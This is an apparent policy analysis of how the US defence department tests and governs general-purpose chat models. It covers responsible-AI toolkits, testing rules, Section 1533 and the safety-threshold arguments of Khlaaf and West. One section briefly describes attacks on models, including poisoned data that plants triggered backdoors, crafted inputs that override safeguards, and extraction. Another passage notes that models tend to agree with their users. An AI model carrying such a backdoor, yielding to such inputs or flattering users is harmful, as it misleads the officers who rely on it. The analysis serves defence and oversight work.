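"Governable" also becomes vaguer when applied to a chat model. Unintended behaviour is any departure from a system's intended functions, and a chat model's intended functions include most kinds of paperwork. If an officer asks it to compare two evacuation routes and it gives poor advice, the model has made a mistake, but it is unclear whether the officer used it outside its intended use.

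Detecting unfamiliar inputs also helps less here. The vendor's training text is so broad that almost any staff document resembles some of it, and the vendor rarely shows that text to customers. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on GAO's findings, reports that one Air Force respondent to a GAO survey raised a similar problem, complaining that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

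A team could still measure uncertainty by asking the model the same question ten times. If seven answers give a program's budget as $4.2 million and three give other figures, the agreement is 70%. The team might have a person check every figure with less than 90% agreement. This would catch some invented figures but miss any error that the model makes consistently, for example because the uploaded document was out of date. The 90% cutoff also would not make sense for a speech, since ten good drafts should differ. The team would need a separate measure and threshold for each kind of work.

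The department also needs a numerical threshold for switching the model off. Two million people used GenAI.mil in one week. If each had asked ten questions, and one answer in 100,000 had been dangerously wrong, the site would have given 200 dangerous answers that week, or more than one an hour. A rule to shut the site down after the first dangerous answer would close it almost at once. The department would have to decide what rate it can tolerate and find a way to count these answers, which users don't reliably notice or report.

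One question in the toolkit touches on the problem by having teams look for factors that "will be difficult to operationalize or measure" and consider how these affect their estimates of risk. An honest team would list several for a chat model, but the list wouldn't stop the project. CDAO's launch notice for the newer toolkit mentions assessments, questions and tools, but no threshold.

### Why the toolkits leave the numbers to projects

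CDAO deliberately left the numbers out. According to the Department of Defense guide, uses, risks and priorities vary widely across the department, and project teams should define measures and thresholds because they "have the domain expertise to understand what is appropriate". Brooks adds that existing assessment processes can overwhelm a small team.

This argument is good but incomplete. Recall high enough to spot a convoy is too low for counting its missile trucks. One wrong figure in a hundred may be acceptable in the first draft of a newsletter but not in a fuel order. If a central office imposed one threshold on all these tasks, it would be wrong for most of them, and teams would probably learn to write whatever satisfied the form.

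However, while the argument shows that a central office shouldn't choose the values, it doesn't justify letting a project field a model without any. The department could require every project to write down a measure, a threshold and the name of the official who will stop the system if it falls short, while letting the team choose them. CDAO seems to have seen part of this gap. It promised in the guide that later versions would include a tool for assigning accountability at the gates, and advice on suitable benchmarks and test metrics for common models and uses.

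The argument also assumes that there is a project whose members know the task the AI is used for. The vehicle finder has one. For a department-wide chat model, the team that runs the website knows about security and user accounts, while a logistics officer knows what a good supply plan looks like. The website team could complete a SHIELD assessment without considering supply plans, and the officer probably doesn't think of opening a chat window as an AI project. The toolkit covers "teams of one", but these are people who develop an AI capability themselves.

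The department hasn't always set criteria use by use, either. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered CDAO to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for buying models. That criterion applies to every purchase, but objectivity here mostly concerns ideological bias, and a model could do well on it and still be bad at logistics.

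### What force the toolkits have now

Nextgov's *Pentagon releases responsible AI toolkit* (2023) reported that the department called the first toolkit a "voluntary process" when CDAO released it. The guide disclaims any legal or policy authority. It presents the toolkit as useful preparation for reviews that do have authority, such as legal reviews and the authorization to operate, which is the security approval that software needs before it runs on a military network.

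Other documents impose stronger requirements based on some of the same ideas. DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires projects to show that they have plans to stay consistent with the ethical principles and the 2022 strategy, and a completed toolkit is one way to show this. A Department of Defense instruction on public affairs ties the use of AI to the same principles and strategy. It also requires staff to verify that official information is fit for release before releasing it. For that one use, a person must therefore make a decision, but without a numerical standard.

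The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* came out in June 2024, six months before the newer toolkit, so it relied on the first one. It called for guardrails in line with that toolkit where needed, and for tests in a controlled environment to make sure that generative tools "operate as expected". It did not define expected operation, so testers still had to find out what that meant for each tool.

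Limited evidence suggests that projects don't always follow the responsible AI guidelines. In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed ten military services and agencies about one use of AI each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, four said that no requirements for their project matched the responsible AI tenets. Four had identified no operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. A Marine Corps respondent said that the responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. Ten cases can't represent the whole department, and the answers were self-reported. But Eisner's (2026) *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* draws the same general conclusion from GAO's report, and uneven adherence is to be expected when the process is voluntary.

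The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that the department work with NIST and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to keep refining its responsible AI and generative AI frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits. The January 2026 strategy cites the Action Plan but promises to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", and it orders CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with the strategy.

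The memorandum's list of "blockers" that the strategy set out to remove includes data sharing, security approvals, testing and contracting. Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among them, but the memorandum covers it in a separate passage that changes what the term means. That passage rejects models with ideological "tuning" and requires models free of vendors' usage limits that could rule out lawful military uses. Some of the toolkit's questions, such as which definition of fairness a project should use, may now be awkward for CDAO, but those on errors, monitoring and shutdown don't conflict with the new meaning.

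CDAO does not appear to have revised or withdrawn either toolkit in response. The first toolkit's website was online in September 2025, the Department of the Air Force still listed the 2022 strategy on its site in March 2026, and the launch notice for the newer toolkit was on CDAO's site in July 2026. This is some evidence that the documents remain available, but little evidence of how many teams use them. According to GAO's October 2026 report, CDAO's policy branch plans to write new AI policy or adjust existing policy. The branch is checking uses of AI against current policy in joint exercises with other agencies to find gaps and safety problems.

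The most visible new guidance came from another office. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 2026 memo from the Pentagon's head of contracting policy to acquisition leaders on buying AI that is "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

CDAO has few people to do the rest. Its responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization. The council that coordinates the work across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its members were busy with a generative AI toolkit. In April 2026, 29 of the strategy's 64 lines of effort were unfinished, nearly four years after it was released. Project teams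 will probably have to wait a long time for the promised benchmarks for common models.

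## What the testing rules leave unspecified for general-purpose models

Because the toolkits are voluntary, a binding standard for chat models would have to come from the testing rules. Paragraph 1.1.b of the Department of Defense manual on AI testing excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Generative AI produces new text, images or code, and includes Gemini and ChatGPT.) The same sentence says an update will follow when test procedures for these systems mature, but it gives no date or criteria for maturity.

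Despite the exclusion, the broader instruction on operational testing covers everything the department buys through its acquisition system, including chat models. A program that fields one may therefore still need a test plan and trials with typical users, but it has no AI-specific rules to follow on datasets, metrics or access to the model.

This gap affects combat as well as office work. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The manual's procedures suit the vision models in such a system, but its exclusion clause leaves out the language model.

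The manual mentions one typical failure of generative models, hallucination, which its glossary defines as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". It lists hallucinations among the conditions that may push a system outside its expected bounds, which test plans must account for. A program could cite this requirement to justify testing for hallucinations, but the manual sets no acceptable rate. Testers can apply the definition to a summary by comparing it with the original, but the definition works poorly when an officer asks a question without attaching a document. An invented budget figure, for example, is not nonsensical, and there is no provided source for it to contradict.

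### Later rules

No later rule appears to have filled the gap. The department published a guidebook on developmental testing of AI in February 2025, two months after the manual, but it is guidance rather than a rule. DAU's log of acquisition policy, which runs to April 2026, lists no rule on testing generative AI. DOT&E's web page on the instruction and its manuals, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, mentions no update covering generative AI.

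Newer documents address related problems. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) is a manual on testing systems against cyberattack during development. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) covers guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on September 8, 2026. The October 2026 memo on "truth-seeking" AI comes closer, but it is guidance for buying models rather than a procedure for testing them. In *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Federation of American Scientists urges the department to move beyond "vendor-led or ad hoc evaluations".

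There is a reasonable case for waiting to write a testing rule for general-purpose models. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page of the developmental testing office, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging", and a rule written too early could force programs to run poor tests for years. But the department went ahead with the models before the rule was written.

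### Applying the manual to a commercial language model

A program could follow the manual voluntarily. The table shows how far it would get with a model like ChatGPT.

| The manual's demand | Can the program meet it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches performance metrics set in the requirements process | For one defined task, yes; for general use, no | Technical: no bounded task |
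| Testers have access to training data and methods | Rarely | Contractual: vendors keep them secret |
| An independent test dataset shares no item with the training data | Nearly, by writing new items | Cost, though only the vendor can check for overlap |
| Evidence covers the full operational space | Not for general use | Technical: nobody can list the conditions |
| Accuracy is the percentage of correct outputs | For questions with a fixed answer, yes; for open-ended text, no | Technical: no test oracle |

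**Performance metrics.** The manual assumes that a developer can keep training a model until it meets the metrics in the requirement. A commercial vendor finishes training a general-purpose model before the department writes any requirement, and is unlikely to retrain it to improve its arithmetic for a task such as fuel planning. The department can still test the finished model against its own metric, then accept it, reject it or adjust it, for example by adding standing instructions to every request.

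Choosing the metric is harder. Suppose 90% of requests are for letters, 9% for summaries and 1% for fuel calculations, and the model does acceptable work on 98%, 95% and 60% of them, respectively. Its overall score, weighted by use, is about 97%. Eliminating every fuel error would add only 0.4 percentage points, while improving the letters from 98% to 99% would add 0.9. A vendor trying to raise the score would therefore work on the letters. Weighting by harm would fix this, but somebody would have to judge how many clumsy letters are as bad as one wrong fuel calculation, which can't be determined by testing.

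**Access to training data and methods.** Under the manual, testers should see the data, parameters and training settings, but commercial laboratories treat most of these as trade secrets. A laboratory could let cleared testers inspect the material, so the obstacle is contractual.

According to Courtney (2026) in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, the department has so little access because it buys much of its AI as commercial items and often accepts the vendor's licence terms instead of negotiating broader government rights. Such licences can restrict use to particular programs, users or environments. The January 2026 strategy calls for "any lawful use" language in future contracts, but this expands the department's permitted uses of a model without letting testers see more of it.

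With access to the training data, testers could check whether it contains their questions, find military subjects it barely covers, and search for planted documents. They could also check whether a vendor trained its model on flawed data, a concern GAO raises in a review of federal AI purchases. A tester can look through 50,000 video frames, but nobody could read all of a language model's training text, so even full access would mostly allow automated searches. Testers can still measure a good deal without it by asking questions and grading the answers, so secrecy probably hinders them less than it would with a vehicle finder.

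Testers who have never seen a model's training data can't prove that their test dataset is independent of it. They can come close by writing new questions, especially about unpublished scenarios or events after the model's training ended. NIST is taking a similar approach with its AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

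By the same arithmetic as for the trucks, showing that a model meets a 99% requirement takes 299 questions, all answered correctly, or 11,960 for 40 kinds of staff work. Writing them at two hours each would take about 24,000 hours, or three months for 50 people. The department could pay for this, but finding the people may be difficult. DOT&E reported for fiscal year 2025 that the department must invest in recruiting, training and keeping staff with skills in AI, among other fields.

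Even with enough staff, testers can't tell which of their questions resemble the training data unless they can see that data. They also can't keep the test questions from the developer if the model runs on the vendor's computers, because those computers receive every question. The contract would have to stop the vendor from storing the questions.

Testers must define the operational space, collect evidence and explain why the system should perform well throughout it. For the vehicle finder, testers can use their knowledge of cameras to choose what to vary, such as light, weather and angle. For a chat model, even ten factors with five levels each, such as subject, document length and the user's experience, give almost 10 million combinations. Pairwise testing would reduce these to a few dozen, but the tests would be useful only if the testers had chosen the right factors.

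Testers could easily miss a factor that affects a model's advice. Language models tend to agree with their users, so an officer who writes "I prefer the northern route, do you agree?" may get different advice from one who asks which route is better. A tester who didn't know about this tendency would have no reason to vary the wording of the test questions.

Inferring how a model will perform between tested conditions is also risky. The department's testing office notes on its web page that machine-learning systems often show "chaotic changes in response to small input variations". A vehicle finder that works in light rain and heavy rain will probably work in moderate rain, but two requests that mean the same thing to an officer may lead a general-purpose model to produce quite different plans, so success with one is limited evidence about the other. More money would pay for more tests but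 wouldn't produce a complete list of conditions to test.

### Why open-ended text has no simple accuracy score

The manual's accuracy metric assumes that every output is either right or wrong and that the tester has a way to tell which. Some of a chat model's outputs meet these conditions, but many don't.

| Output | Possible oracle | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A figure from a document | Software compares it with the document | The document may be out of date |
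| A computer program | Automated tests run it | It may contain faults that the tests don't trigger |
| A summary | A reader checks each claim against the original | The reader also needs a list of points that should be there |
| An evacuation plan | Experts judge it | Experts disagree |
| A forecast of an enemy's next move | Later events | The answer comes too late, and one outcome says little about a 70% forecast |

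One way to score a longer text is to break it into claims. Precision is then the share of claims that the sources support, and recall is the share of required points that the text includes. This works fairly well for a summary, though two officers may write different lists of required points.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on whether testers count claims or whole reports. Suppose that a report contains 40 claims and each has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The whole report then has a 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, chance of being free of errors. A vendor could advertise 95% accuracy even though about seven reports in eight contained a mistake. For 95% of reports to be free of errors, about 99.87% of claims would have to be correct. A requirement for "95% accuracy" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether it refers to claims or reports.

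Plans and recommendations are even harder to score, because expert judgement is the only standard for checking them. Suppose two experienced planners judge the same 200 evacuation plans from a model. Each accepts 140, but they disagree on 40, so both accept 120 and at least one accepts 160. The model scores 60% if both must approve and 80% if one is enough. That 20-point difference comes entirely from the grading rule. More graders would give a steadier average, but it would still be an average of opinions, and planners trained in the same school may make the same mistakes.

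Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* describes a pilot in which the department had more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compare three language models for military medicine. The pilot suggests that the department can find enough qualified judges when a use falls within one profession. But it was a red-team test, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Such tests are good at finding faults, but the share of attempts that succeed does not measure the error rate in ordinary use. Comparing three models also does not show whether the best one is good enough.

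The manual suggests a cheaper technique called differential testing, in which testers give similar systems the same input and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. For example, the department could ask Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok for the same budget figure. If two models are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one question in 400. If half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same outdated web page, both will be wrong on at least one question in 40, and they may well give the same wrong answer. Differential testing is also less useful for plans, because two good plans can differ.

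Testers could also have a language model grade the answers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are bad, and the grader catches 16 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It will flag 65 answers in total, more than three times the true number of bad ones, and a model that meets a 3% limit on bad answers will appear to fail. Testers can correct for this if they know the grader's error rates, but they need a sample that experts have already judged to measure those rates.

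When experts largely agree on what a good answer is, as they might when judging whether a summary of a medical note is safe, getting enough of their time is a matter of cost. Hiring more experts won't solve the technical problem that arises when competent experts disagree about what a good answer is.

### Section 1533

Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence bill, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1533, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) reproduces in full, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a cross-functional team to assess AI models. The head of CDAO leads the team, and its members come from the military departments, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the offices responsible for information technology, research and buying.

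The team must write a standardised assessment framework for the models that the department uses, along with guidelines for evaluating future ones. The framework must include:

- performance standards for AI models
- requirements for documenting how developers built them
- test procedures, and methods and time periods for validating models
- compliance with ethical principles
- security requirements, including those of the government's approval program for cloud services
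- procedures for using other agencies' assessments

Several of these items address the problems above. The documentation requirement could give testers more information about training, although the section doesn't require vendors to hand over their data. The last item could let the department use results from NIST instead of writing every test itself. The team must also set assessment levels according to the risk of each use.

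The section also requires the Secretary to designate functional leads, organisations that know a field and can set assessment standards for it. These leads could supply the subject knowledge that the team behind a department-wide chat model lacks. CDAO itself is responsible for business systems and provides guidance on commercial models.

Congress set no thresholds. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, find this understandable, because numbers in a statute could quickly become outdated and would be hard to change. But they criticise the section for leaving terms such as "governance structures" undefined and for allowing so much time when companies release new models several times a year. The section also gives no method for judging open-ended text. The team must solve this problem or restrict its standards to work that testers can score.

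The Secretary must use the framework to assess every "major" AI system. A system is major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military or administrative work, and it is part of, or materially affects, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil meets the user threshold, with almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). However, a language model that helps a 50-person cell choose targets would fall outside the definition. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems, with the gravest consequences, may have only a few users.

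The deadlines extend well beyond the present.

| Deadline | Required step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Secretary establishes the team | No public notice apparent |
| January 1, 2027 | Secretary designates the functional leads | Due within weeks |
| June 1, 2027 | Team completes the framework | Not yet due |
| January 1, 2028 | Secretary completes the assessments of major systems | Not yet due |
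| December 31, 2030 | Team closes and another office takes over | Not yet due |

The lack of a public notice is weak evidence that the department missed the first deadline. The law requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of each of the first four steps, but it doesn't require a public announcement. Either way, program managers can't expect a finished framework before mid-2027. The assessment of GenAI.mil could come as late as two years after the site opened.

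Courtney expects the framework to arrive too late for the priority AI projects in the January 2026 strategy, which include GenAI.mil. Until then, each service sets its own standard of evidence for an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts engine failures, the Navy would not even have to review that evidence before testing the model for its ships' turbines. The Army and the Navy could also reach opposite conclusions about the same chat model.

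Other policies favour speed. A June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered a review of procurement within 120 days to bring in the most advanced models quickly, and Basumallik and colleagues see no clear link between that review and the team's guidelines. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that Section 218 of the same defence act creates an alternative test pathway to "enhance agility" in new software programs. He also suspects that the department may apply the framework with less attention to safety than the text of Section 1533 implies, because the strategy tolerates risk.

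The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could probably waive parts of the AI testing manual for a program, but not the duty to assess major systems under Section 1533. Any thresholds the team chooses might be easier to waive, because Congress didn't write them into law.

### Parallel duties for intelligence agencies

Section 6602 of the same act also requires the intelligence agencies' chief information officer and chief AI officer to identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could reuse, and to adopt policies and contract terms that support reuse (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Kraus adds that each agency must track the efficacy, safety, fairness and other qualities of the AI systems it buys or builds.

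Section 6603 deals with publicly available models in classified settings. It calls for policies on testing standards for common uses of AI, covering nine qualities, including performance, safety, "appropriateness" and "trustworthiness". A tester can measure performance on a defined use, but appropriateness would need its own definition and judges.

Organising the standards around common uses avoids part of the problem with a general licence. A standard for summarising foreign news reports, for example, covers a bounded task, and the summaries can be checked against the source. Reuse could also spread the cost of testing across agencies. But a summariser that works on news reports may do badly on intercepted conversations full of slang, so an agency that borrows it would still need to test it on its own material. Some agencies, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency, belong to both the department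 and the intelligence community, and may have to reconcile two sets of standards for the same model.

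## The case for holding general-purpose models to existing safety thresholds

One answer to this gap is that the department needs no new standard for general-purpose models, because the standards for other dangerous technology already apply to them. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal make this case in two papers. Khlaaf is a safety engineer who says in *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a 2026 Democracy Now! interview, that she worked in aviation and the nuclear field before joining OpenAI.

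The case for existing thresholds concerns safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill people or destroy something vital. Engineers who build such a system specify its use, find out how much risk society accepts for that use, and give an independent assessor evidence that the system stays within that limit. On this view, the military shouldn't field a general-purpose model for any use for which it can't pass this assessment. The AI Now Institute goes further and sees strong grounds for a moratorium on military uses of AI until such evidence exists.

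### How the argument runs

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the mathematical analysis of risk. A society's risk tolerance is the amount of risk it will bear, and a risk threshold is the level above which someone must act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risk and the public's representatives should decide how much of it to accept.

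No legislature or international body has agreed on safety thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own instead, and have justified this by saying that the United States must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China. As a result, the people who build the systems decide how much risk soldiers and civilians will bear.

They also accuse AI firms of "safety revisionism", meaning that the firms kept the established terms of safety engineering but gave them weaker meanings.

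| Term | Established meaning | Meaning that Khlaaf and West find among AI firms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing a system from harming people, the environment or critical assets | Steering a model towards human intentions, or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting | A basis for setting targets, or an argument that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" |
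| Red-teaming | A staged attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond | Probing a model for harmful outputs, then adjusting its safeguards |

The change matters most for the safety case, which traditionally shows that a system meets a threshold set beforehand. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the safety case to help set the threshold. A company that writes both can choose a threshold its system already meets. A promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" is also hard to check, since it includes no number or definition of catastrophe.

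Khlaaf and West also reject general benchmarks as a substitute for testing a stated use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a good score on puzzles can't establish that a model is fit to find targets. Khlaaf and West criticize Task Force Lima for evaluating general capabilities, and they also criticize its replacement by a new cell for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military systems, and that the department had recently cut DOT&E by half.

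The charge of revisionism is accurate about the wording but less convincing about the motive. The companies' frameworks partly address dangers that standards for reactors and aircraft never covered, such as a stranger using a model to build a weapon. A company could reasonably need both kinds of safety work, but an official who mistakes one for the other could approve a system that causes harm. Khlaaf and West warn that this can happen, though they infer it from the wording and don't document a case. Even so, a vendor's safety case is poor evidence that a system is safe for a military use the case never mentions.

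### One failure in a billion flight hours

Civil aviation has the clearest example of an established threshold. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) updated its requirements for large passenger aircraft in August 2024 with *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Under the rule, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause one. A companion circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives numbers for each level of severity.

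| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

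The limit of one in a billion comes from Concorde. British regulators wanted the combined probability of all catastrophic system failures to stay below one in 10 million per flight hour. Analysing every hazard together was impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 ways for such a failure to happen and gave each an equal share of the total probability. The limit therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole.

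This number rests partly on a convenient guess, and the FAA warns that meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. But unlike an AI vendor's general promise of safety, the threshold is public, applies to every manufacturer, and gets stricter as the harm gets worse.

Other industries use less extreme limits. Khlaaf and West cite safety integrity levels, which grade a protective function, such as an emergency shutdown, by how often it may fail when needed. The lowest level allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases, and the highest in 0.001% to 0.01%.

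### Why testing alone can't prove it

Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring this probability down to 5%. That happens when λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so T ≈ 3/λ. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives nearly the same answers as the 29 and 299 trucks calculated earlier for the vehicle finder.

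| Limit on failures | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (safety integrity level 1) | 30 trials |
| 1 in 100 (level 2) | 300 trials |
| 1 in 1,000 (level 3) | 3,000 trials |
| 1 in 10,000 (level 4) | 30,000 trials |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log 3 billion hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

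Software reliability was hard to demonstrate long before language models. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found that classical statistical methods require an infeasible amount of testing for any life-critical software. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concluded that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

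Aviation therefore relies heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and built a system. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, and lets manufacturers use "development assurance" to limit errors. Engineers write down every requirement, check that the list is complete, verify the design against it and make sure that one fault can't spread. The worse the possible harm, the more rigorous this work must be. But it doesn't produce a failure rate for the software. According to the aviation software standard, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, safety assessors can't use software levels the way they use hardware failure rates.

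This kind of evidence is hard to get for neural networks. In an ordinary program, an engineer can trace a requirement such as "close the valve above 200 degrees" to a few lines of code and inspect them. In a large language model, the behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no small group of them corresponds neatly to the requirement. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) holds that very high confidence requires a thorough understanding of a critical component's design, and considers this infeasible for machine learning.

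One solution is to rely on the model as little as possible. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends aiming for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". For example, a language model could propose fuel orders while a simple conventional program rejects any order outside fixed limits. Engineers could then assure the simple program to a high standard. This is consistent with holding general-purpose models to existing safety thresholds, because the threshold applies to the whole system. But it works only when someone can write a rule for rejecting bad outputs, and nobody can write one that reliably rejects bad evacuation plans.

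Testing can still support modest thresholds. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists design, the development process, prior experience, testing and formal analysis (mathematical proof) as possible sources of evidence. A buyer of a commercial language model has little access to its design or development process, and formal analysis is far from covering models of that size, so the buyer has to rely mainly on prior experience and testing.

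The department could easily grade the 300 or so answers needed to test a model against a limit of one bad answer in 100. A limit of one in a million would take 3 million graded answers. At five minutes each, grading them would occupy 125 people for a year. The thresholds view would thus allow general-purpose models in many defined uses and exclude them mainly where a rare error could kill.

### How commercial models widen the routes of attack

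Accidental errors are only part of the risk. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that commercial models also give an enemy more ways into a military system. If a contractor trains the vehicle finder on footage from the department, an enemy who wants to corrupt it must get at the footage or the people who handle it. A commercial language model learns from the public web, many outside workers rate its answers, and anyone with an account can study it. The main routes are:

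- **Poisoned data.** An attacker plants material on web pages that developers will later collect. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a chosen trigger.
- **Corrupt feedback.** Workers who rate or edit training answers can degrade the model on selected subjects, by malice or by carelessness.
- **Crafted inputs.** Certain wordings make a model ignore its safeguards or give wrong answers, and an attack developed on one model often works on others.
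- **Extraction.** By sending many queries, an attacker can recover pieces of the training data or train a copy of the model, without ever stealing its files.

An enemy can also practise on the public version of a model. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that adversaries don't need to breach the Pentagon's systems because they can harvest the logic of the public models underlying them. The vendor is another weak point. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that xAI's Grok praised Hitler in 2025 because xAI had changed the model's standing instructions. An outsider who gained the same access could make changes that are harder to notice.

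Military engineers usually manage such risks through traceability, a record of every component and every step from development to manufacture. Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that anyone can produce such a record for a commercial model, because the sources of its data and labour are unknown. Records of use can be poor as well. A US military spokesperson told Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths, that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. Without that information, nobody can count a model's failures in service or compare them with a threshold.

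*Mind the Gap* recommends that governments require traceability for all military AI and keep personal data out of commercial models' training, since an enemy could use that data to find and target people. It also urges them to assess whether they can build military-only foundation models without commercial sources. Khlaaf and colleagues do not call such models a solution, conceding that they would still make errors and could still leak data through their answers.

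Separation has another drawback that they don't consider. A language model trained only on traceable sources would probably be weaker, because much of a model's general ability comes from training on an enormous amount of text. Separation makes most sense for a small set of sensitive uses, where a narrower model might be enough. The evidence for the attacks also comes largely from researchers' demonstrations, which show that the attacks are possible but not how likely they are against a guarded military network. Still, the security certification for GenAI.mil covers data handling and would not reveal a backdoor inside a model.

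### Narrow models, office work and the cost of waiting

Critics can point out that narrow neural networks fail the same standard. The vehicle finder is also opaque, and with 90% recall it misses one truck in ten. Khlaaf largely accepts this. She told Democracy Now! that older vision systems are also flawed, and *Mind the Gap* criticises Lavender and Gospel, Israeli targeting systems that are not foundation models. The institute's moratorium would cover both narrow and general-purpose models.

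The strong argument for preferring narrow models is therefore the one from stated uses, not the one from opacity. A narrow model comes with a task, and an official can set a threshold for that task. Khlaaf and West add that training a model for general tasks multiplies the ways it can fail.

Much of what people do with chat models, such as drafting and searching, is not safety-critical. Aviation's rules make a similar allowance, since they set no limit on failures with no safety effect. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that some experimental and research contracts may not need a risk assessment. But she excluded the department's 2025 contracts with the four AI companies, because the announcement mentioned "critical national security challenges".

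The FAA's treatment of passenger entertainment suggests how to decide which systems may fail often. A seat-back screen may, but the manufacturer must show that it can't start a fire or disturb the systems that fly the aircraft. For a chat model, the department would have to show that an error in a draft or summary can't go unnoticed and lead to a dangerous decision.

That can be difficult, because office work often feeds into operations. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! about a case in which the Israeli military used a language model to translate intercepted Arabic. The model confused "payment" with "payload", and people ended up on a target list before somebody caught the mistake. Khlaaf and West warn that such errors build up when one model's output becomes another's input, as happens when the vehicle finder works with a second model that identifies vehicle types.

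Waiting for better evidence also has risks, because a unit without AI tools may react too late and lose people. The Belfer Center says foundation models have opened up new military applications by processing large amounts of data quickly and accurately. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

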